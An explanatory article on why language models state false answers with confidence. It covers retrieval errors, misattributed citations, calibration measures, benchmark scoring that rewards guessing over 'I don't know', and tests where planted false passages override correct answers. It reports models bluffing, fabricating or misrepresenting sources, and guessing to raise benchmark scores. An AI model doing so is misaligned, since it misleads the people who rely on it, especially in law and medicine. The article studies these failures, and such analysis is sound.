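# Overconfident answers from language models and the lack of verification in law, medicine and science

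## What it means for a model to be overconfident about what it retrieves

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, after which it can answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Some of those answers are false. Researchers call a plausible false statement by a model a hallucination, and hallucinations do the most damage when they are worded just like the true statements around them. A model is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its share of correct answers warrants. For example, a model that presents a hundred answers as near-certain is overconfident if only seventy are right, even though seventy may be a good score.

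Many chatbots and professional research tools now search for documents before they answer, and cite what they find. This mostly helps, but readers who see a citation may also trust that the document supports the answer. A model can overstate that support as well as the answer itself.

### Recall and retrieval

A model can get a fact from its training or from documents retrieved for it. When a model recalls a fact from training, it answers from its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. There is no document to point to, and the parameters can't contain anything that happened after the training data ends. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives, so that the model can answer from them.

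How well a model recalls facts is a poor guide to how well it keeps to a supplied document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) separately tested the same models on recalling obscure facts from Wikipedia without tools, answering questions with a search tool, and writing long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus on recall (57.1% to 30.6%) but lower on keeping to the document (36.2% to 62.1%). With search, the two were nearly level, at 74.8% and 73.2%.

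Recall has since become much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields that include law and health, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy as of December 2026, with 79% of questions right. The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon had one of the two lowest rates, 4%, so when it lacked the answer it almost never gave a wrong one. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the next lowest, 8%. The rate therefore measures restraint, which a model can have without much knowledge. Models often lack this restraint, partly because most tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know".

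### One question through a retrieval system

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system of the kind companies use, tested it on questions from finance, law and medicine, and sorted its failures into sixteen types. For one question, the system had to determine which of two defendants in two court judgments, H. Price or G. Torres, had the longer sentence. It answered Torres, although Price got eight years and Torres got four.

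Such a system cuts its documents into passages before anyone asks a question. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A cut in the wrong place can separate a passage from the words that name its subject. When the researchers asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer because it referred to the Philippines only as "the country".

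The search step compares the question with the stored passages and returns the closest ones. It typically errs by missing a relevant passage. For example, when a question is about two people, the closest passages may all concern one of them. The search worked for Price and Torres, and its results included the passage with Price's eight years.

The system failed on this question at the ranking step, where a second model reorders the results by relevance and passes on only those above a cut-off. The Price passage fell below it. Irrelevant passages can also rank too high. When asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, the system answered the New York Stock Exchange because of such passages, which mentioned New York. The answer was not in the documents. The top result is also not always the best one. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via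 Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that with a common search model, accuracy was 11% higher with the top nine documents than with the top one alone.

Next the system assembles the prompt from the question and the remaining passages. The model doesn't receive anything that was dropped earlier, so here it got Torres's four years and nothing about Price. Adding more passages to be safe has a drawback. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, a review of the field, that models make poorer use of evidence in the middle of irrelevant text. The passages may also be false or contradict what the model would have recalled.

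The model then generates its answer. It should have abstained because H. Price's sentence was missing from the retrieved text, but it declared Torres's sentence the longer, "compared to H. Price, whose sentence is not mentioned in the provided context". Errors can also start at this step even when the earlier steps worked. When asked to summarise the medical history of a patient who had been generally healthy before his symptoms began, the system produced a history of Parkinson's disease that appeared nowhere in the retrieved text.

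The pipeline that Leung and colleagues describe ends with the answer, but commercial products usually attach a citation. Here the obvious citation would be the Torres judgment, which exists and does give four years. A reader who opened it would notice no error and would still have the wrong defendant.

A citation may well be correct without showing where the answer came from. Some systems write the answer first and then look for a supporting document. Even a model that cites as it writes may answer from recall and then attach whichever document seems to match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

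The step that fails most often varies by system. In *TaSR-RAG* (2026), 64.5% of one system's failures arose after search and ranking had finished. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of another system's errors to retrieval and 31.0% to wrong answers despite the right evidence being in the prompt. The two papers categorize errors differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in both systems a large share of the errors would have remained even with perfect search.

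### True, supported, sure

Readers easily run together whether an answer is true, whether its source supports it, and how sure it sounds. All three can come apart. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers, correctly, that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife. The answer is true and the source does not support it. Conversely, a model can report a mistaken document accurately, and then the citation is fine and the answer false. (A Stanford team coded the output of legal research tools along the same lines, with one verdict for correctness and another for grounding.)

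Readers can't tell from an answer alone whether its sources are reliable and accurately cited. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. On a medical question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation matched its source. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100% of those citations misrepresented the page.

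A model gives three different signals of how confident it is, one of which is internal. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and developers can often read these numbers. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence in answer B. For open questions, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a method in which the model is given its own answer and asked whether it is true, and the probabilities of "true" and "false" are compared. But token probabilities describe text and need not match the probabilities of real events. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) tested two models on ten prompts, such as rolling a six-sided die. Every response was a valid outcome, but the token probabilities consistently differed from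 the theoretical ones.

A model can also state its confidence as a figure, such as "I'm 70% sure". The model generates that figure as text, so it isn't guaranteed to reflect the internal numbers. Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated figures do. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), however, reports that earlier comparisons disagree and that which signal looks better can depend on the method of measurement, even for identical answers.

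Most readers have only the tone of the prose to judge a model's confidence by. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that hedges may reflect a learned style of communication more than anything about the answer. Hedges are also vague, even when they are apt. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people who translate "possible" into a number split into two groups, one near zero and the other near fifty percent.

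### Measuring the gap

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) writes the condition as

$$\Pr\left(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{conf} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. No real system meets this exactly, so researchers measure how far off it is. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* (2019) credits to Naeini and colleagues (2015). One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

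$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are correct. All ten fall into one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. Ten answers is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a model that was right 90% of the time would score six or fewer only about once in eighty tries. ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, which hides the direction of the error, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out, so one has to check the sign of the gap before calling a model overconfident. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 90% of the time would also have an ECE of 0.30.

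The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i - o_i\right)^2$$

A lower score is better. In the example, each correct answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the total and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the average is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. If the model had stated 60% throughout, the score would have been $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$. No other single figure gives a lower score on these ten answers, so overstating confidence does not improve the score. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

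Stating 60% for everything brings the ECE down to zero, and yet it is not much use to anyone who wants to know which four answers to distrust. Compare a model that put 90% on the six right answers and 10% on the four wrong ones:

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 |

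Of the two models that beat the original, the last has the worse ECE but is far more useful because it has higher sensitivity, as Steyvers and Peters call it. They define sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence scores would give 0.5. GPT-3.5 reached 0.778 on a multiple-choice test but was still overconfident.

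All of these measures require marking each answer right or wrong, but an answer with a citation can be right in one respect and wrong in another. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models hard questions on law, medicine, research and programming, required citations for factual claims in the first three fields, and checked separately whether each cited source existed as described and whether it contained what the model attributed to it. On research questions, GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode with web search got the reference wrong in 6.4% of claims and the content wrong in 51.6%. Someone who was 90% confident in each of those citations would have been slightly underconfident about whether the sources existed as described, and more than 40 points overconfident about what they contained.

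Retrieval can also directly widen the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, even when it makes the answers more accurate. Jang and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to state its confidence as a number, then tested it with and without a retrieved document. The document raised accuracy but raised confidence more, so the expected calibration error (ECE) also rose. The test covered only one small model and one set of questions.

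### Four checks

A reader or an editor verifies a citation by checking that the source exists, that it contains the quoted words, that it supports the claim, and that it still applies. Each check takes more work than the one before.

Checking whether a cited source exists takes seconds, and search has helped models most with this problem. On the research questions in Fan and colleagues' test, web search cut the share of wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But a dead link doesn't prove that a model invented the source. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, had links that didn't work. One pointed to the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source whose web domain had shut down months earlier.

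Checking a quotation requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall or in a long PDF. Excerpts on a results page are not enough, since the passage may be in a table or a footnote. A keyword search of the full text shows whether the quoted words appear there. But this check works only when the answer quotes something, and a genuine quotation can still mislead if the model has left out a condition in the next sentence.

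Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much longer, because someone has to read and understand the source. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check ten answers to research questions, which contained a little over 120 claims. The work took about ten hours, and the two agreed on 92.5% of the verdicts about content, so even careful readers sometimes differ. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate misrepresented their source, with rates ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. An automated judge produced those verdicts, but it agreed well with human annotators on a sample, so the order of magnitude is probably sound.

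A source can pass all four checks (it exists, contains the words attributed to it, supports the claim and is up to date) and still be poor evidence. By Seo and colleagues' criteria, 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question.

Finding out whether a source still applies takes the most work, because the answer usually lies outside the document. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a project to test chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they held in all four nations, so a check on whether a source applies has to cover place as well as date.

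Law, medicine and science each need all four. A court opinion stays in the databases after a higher court overrules it, and it may never have bound the court in question. An old treatment guideline stays online after a new one replaces it, and a dose that is right for adults can be dangerous for a child. A scientific paper remains easy to find after it is retracted, and its result is often narrower than a one-line summary suggests. Web search also doesn't help equally in all three fields. Fan and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if either its reference or its content failed. They found that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions and from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal questions. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, the legal rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

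## Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala at Georgia Tech. They argue that models start to invent such details because of the way they learn from text, and that later training doesn't remove the habit because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. They prove the claim about learning under simplifying assumptions, but the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and leaves more room for disagreement.

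### How learning from text leads to false statements

A language model first learns to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

The proof shows that a base model that fits its training text well must make certain kinds of error. It assumes that the text contains no false statements, which favors the model, since real text has many and models repeat some of them. The proof can't extend to every possible model, because one that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, but such a model is useless at predicting text.

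It works by comparing two tasks: generating a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. Then build a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge, since it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

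$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").

The judge can fail by accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. That is more than twice its share of the test, which is where the factor of two comes from.

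The judge can also fail by rejecting a true statement, which happens when the model gives that statement too little probability. Suppose the model puts the correct total probability on everything below the cut-off. The true statements there can have only a small combined probability, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest of the total must be on false ones.

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total probability that the training text gives to the same statements. It checks calibration only weakly, at a single cut-off. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit its training text better just by scaling all those probabilities up or down by the same factor.

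If the text never mentions someone's birthday, the judge can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones and does little better than a coin toss. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can then approach one half, and the formula's lower bound on errors can approach 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is low and the lower bound is close to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, makes the same point with pet photos. An algorithm can learn to sort them into cats and dogs, but no algorithm could sort them by the pet's birthday.

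### Facts that appear only once

Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while a private person's may appear only in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

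Facts that appear only once in the text a model has seen help predict its errors because they indicate how much it hasn't seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%. Likewise, if many birthdays appear in the text just once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has to make those up.

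The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The corrections matter less as the training text grows. With $\delta$ at zero and a billion examples, they take about one percentage point off the 20%. With a million examples they take off more than twelve, and the guaranteed error rate drops below 8%. The authors also show that a calibrated model can get by with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much improved.

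The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions put to the model or the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound gives no information once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of individual facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, reports that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

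The singleton rate doesn't explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors list a published paper on their web pages and in their CVs, and other papers cite it, so few references should appear only once in the training data. But models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum and that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but then the singleton rate can't be used to predict how often a model will invent a citation.

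*Why Language Models Hallucinate* classes some errors under "poor models", where the facts are learnable but the model is badly suited to them. For example, in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

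A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output matches the distribution of ordinary text very poorly, so $\delta$ is large and the bound no longer requires errors. The system is badly calibrated in this technical sense, even though it never expresses more confidence than it should.

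### Why a guess beats a blank

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think that developers have too little reason to do it thoroughly. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A randomly guessed birthday, for example, is right one time in 365, so a model that guesses on thousands of such questions scores a few points more than one that abstains.

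"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, saying "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

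Search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but when a search turns up nothing useful, a guess still has a better expected score than "I don't know". Benchmark scores affect models even if nobody trains on the benchmarks, because developers use the scores to choose between training data, methods and versions of a model.

### What a wrong answer should cost

India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, deducts marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in each question.

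The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect a score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$, one sets $t = L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty:

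$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2 for 75%.) The penalty rises steeply near certainty. Someone who wanted a drug dose only from a model that was 99% sure would have to deduct 99 points for each mistake.

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one right answer each. It reports how often each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained. The last three columns below show the scores calculated from those figures with the penalties applied, in points per hundred questions.

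| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers than the other model, but also 49 more wrong ones. Deducting 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for each wrong answer would make their scores equal. So o4-mini is the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, and few lawyers or doctors are likely to think that.

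Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini is careful only by comparison. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 22 right. That is 46% of the questions it answered, below the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 implies, so under that penalty it would have scored higher by not answering any. This is slightly unfair to both models, because nobody had told either one about a penalty.

### Telling the model the rules

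The *Nature* version tests what happens when the question includes the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered almost every question, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction hardly changed o4-mini's accuracy, which was 20.6% without it and 20.2% with it, so GPT-5-mini was also the more accurate model with the rule stated.

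Those figures also show that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on roughly the right questions. If it kept its earlier answers, the additional ones were right only about 9% of the time, compared with about 43% for the original answers. Ordinary accuracy scoring had counted those abstentions against it.

The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and then checked whether the answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results when the question stated no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores at penalties 0 and 1.

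| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, three of the four models gave less than a third as many wrong answers. But all four lost accuracy, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would leave the check out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. This included a penalty of zero, where they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

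Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 points per hundred questions to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### Is scoring really to blame?

Users might prefer a model that always answers. A chatbot that declined half of all factual questions would probably annoy many people, and a wrong guess does little harm when they can check it at a glance. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the Artificial Analysis article that launched the test of recall described below, gives coding as an example of work in which failed attempts are part of the process. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question,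 so tests without one are closer to everyday use.

This objection seems right for some uses and wrong for others, and the penalty can vary accordingly. Someone who wants a best guess every time is choosing a threshold of zero. But checking guesses is often slow. The postgraduates who checked research answers for *HalluHard* spent about five minutes on each claim, and a person who can't check suffers the full harm of a wrong answer. For them, a model that gives twenty-five bad answers for each additional good one is worse than a model that abstains. A model can also give a guess and say that it is one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") don't cover such answers.

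It is harder to tell whether scoring causes much of the guessing. OpenAI itself writes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The direct test would be to train the same model twice, rewarding accuracy alone in one run and penalizing errors in the other, and then compare how often each version guesses. In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues change only the prompt and the procedure for answering. They also compare gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini, but those models differ in many other ways.

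That comparison counts somewhat against them. Both models came from the same company and faced the same public leaderboards, yet one gave about a third as many wrong answers as the other. OpenAI could evidently reduce guessing without waiting for others to change their tests.

The results with stated penalties also suggest that something else is going on. If the models had guessed only because they expected accuracy scoring, then announcing a penalty of 3 should have brought them to zero at worst, since abstaining was always open to them. They kept giving answers that were too often wrong, which suggests that they also misjudged how likely they were to be right. Accuracy scoring is a good explanation of why developers tolerate guessing, and probably a partial explanation of why models do it. It explains less well why a model that has every reason to abstain still fails to pick the right moments.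 (Some developers now reward calibrated confidence during training, which addresses this more directly.)

### AA-Omniscience: recall with a penalty for errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, took up the proposal to penalize errors, but in a new benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. The models get no documents or search tool, and are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

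The questions are narrow and have short answers. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County, and the grading instructions give "Polk County" as an example of a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard. The low scores in the first results are therefore partly due to this design. The team also warns that questions written by GPT-5 might favour models from the same family.

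Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. A response that says "I don't know" and then names two possible answers counts as not attempted, so a model can offer a clearly labelled guess at no risk. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in the four categories, the net score (originally the Omniscience Index) and the hallucination rate are

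$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the highest score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the net score and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. No model exploited the weakness, since even the one that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

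Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but ranked first because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was far less accurate but had a hallucination rate of only 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can look up the missing information.

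Declining to answer when unsure wasn't enough to keep a model in first place. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was around 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, so more than four times out of five when it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

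Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, and Grok 4 had the highest in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A model's overall rank can be misleading for a particular profession. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis rescales the results within each field, so the results can help a law firm choose between models, but they don't show whether models recall law less reliably than medicine.

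### Few wrong answers and a high hallucination rate

By December 2026 the scores were much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. This leaderboard is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, so a direct comparison probably understates the progress.

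The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It failed to give a correct answer on 21%, and its hallucination rate was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.) The same arithmetic gives the wrong answers for the models of November 2025:

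| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave well under half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.1 Opus but had a higher hallucination rate. This is possible because the share of wrong answers is a percentage of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a percentage of only the questions the model didn't get right, and there are fewer of those as the model learns more. For example, a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%.

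A model is also likely to be worst at judging its own accuracy on the remaining questions. OpenAI's post gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline to answer, but a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A model with broad knowledge will often have been trained on text relevant to an obscure question, and if it recalls that text only partly, it can give a convincing wrong answer.

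For someone reading an answer, the more useful figure is how often the model is wrong when it does answer. Leaving partial answers aside, that was about 13% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The hallucination rate is more useful to someone who knows a question is obscure and wants to know whether the model will answer "I don't know". On such questions, Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses wrong more often than not.

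Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of about 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it therefore gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of the share for Claude Fable 5.2. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64. Argon's net score can't be higher than that, and since it gave so few wrong answers, its accuracy was at most about 65%. It must have had less knowledge than Claude Fable 5.2 or declined more questions it could have answered correctly.

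Whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Argon is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The board's penalty of 1 puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead. At a penalty of 3, which suits a user who wants an answer only if the model is at least 75% sure, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall to 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Argon would then score higher if it got just half of the questions right.

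## Experiments with false and true documents placed in the prompt

Documents in the prompt can give a model an answer it lacks, but they can also lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. The study used 100 short factual questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions on subjects that many people get wrong. It tested two models from 2024: GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Without documents, GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama 49. To measure losses, the main analysis covers only the questions that each model got right without documents.

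Each model then answered every question four more times with three short passages in the prompt, of which none, one, two or all three were false. Yigit-Sert found the true passages by searching Wikipedia for the question and the correct answer together and keeping the three best matches. Llama wrote the false ones, following instructions to contradict the correct answer subtly and in the confident tone of an encyclopedia. The prompt included instructions to answer from the passages and, if they conflicted, to choose the most reliable information.

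### How many right answers the models lost

The override rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong with passages in the prompt. If $W$ is the set of questions it gets right unaided, and $E_c$ the part of $W$ that it gets wrong under condition $c$, then

$$\text{override rate}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{|W|}$$

| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
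| None of three | 0.378 (28 of 74) | 0.417 (20 of 48) |
| One of three | 0.419 (31 of 74) | 0.479 (23 of 48) |
| Two of three | 0.459 (34 of 74) | 0.583 (28 of 48) |
| All three | 0.568 (42 of 74) | 0.563 (27 of 48) |

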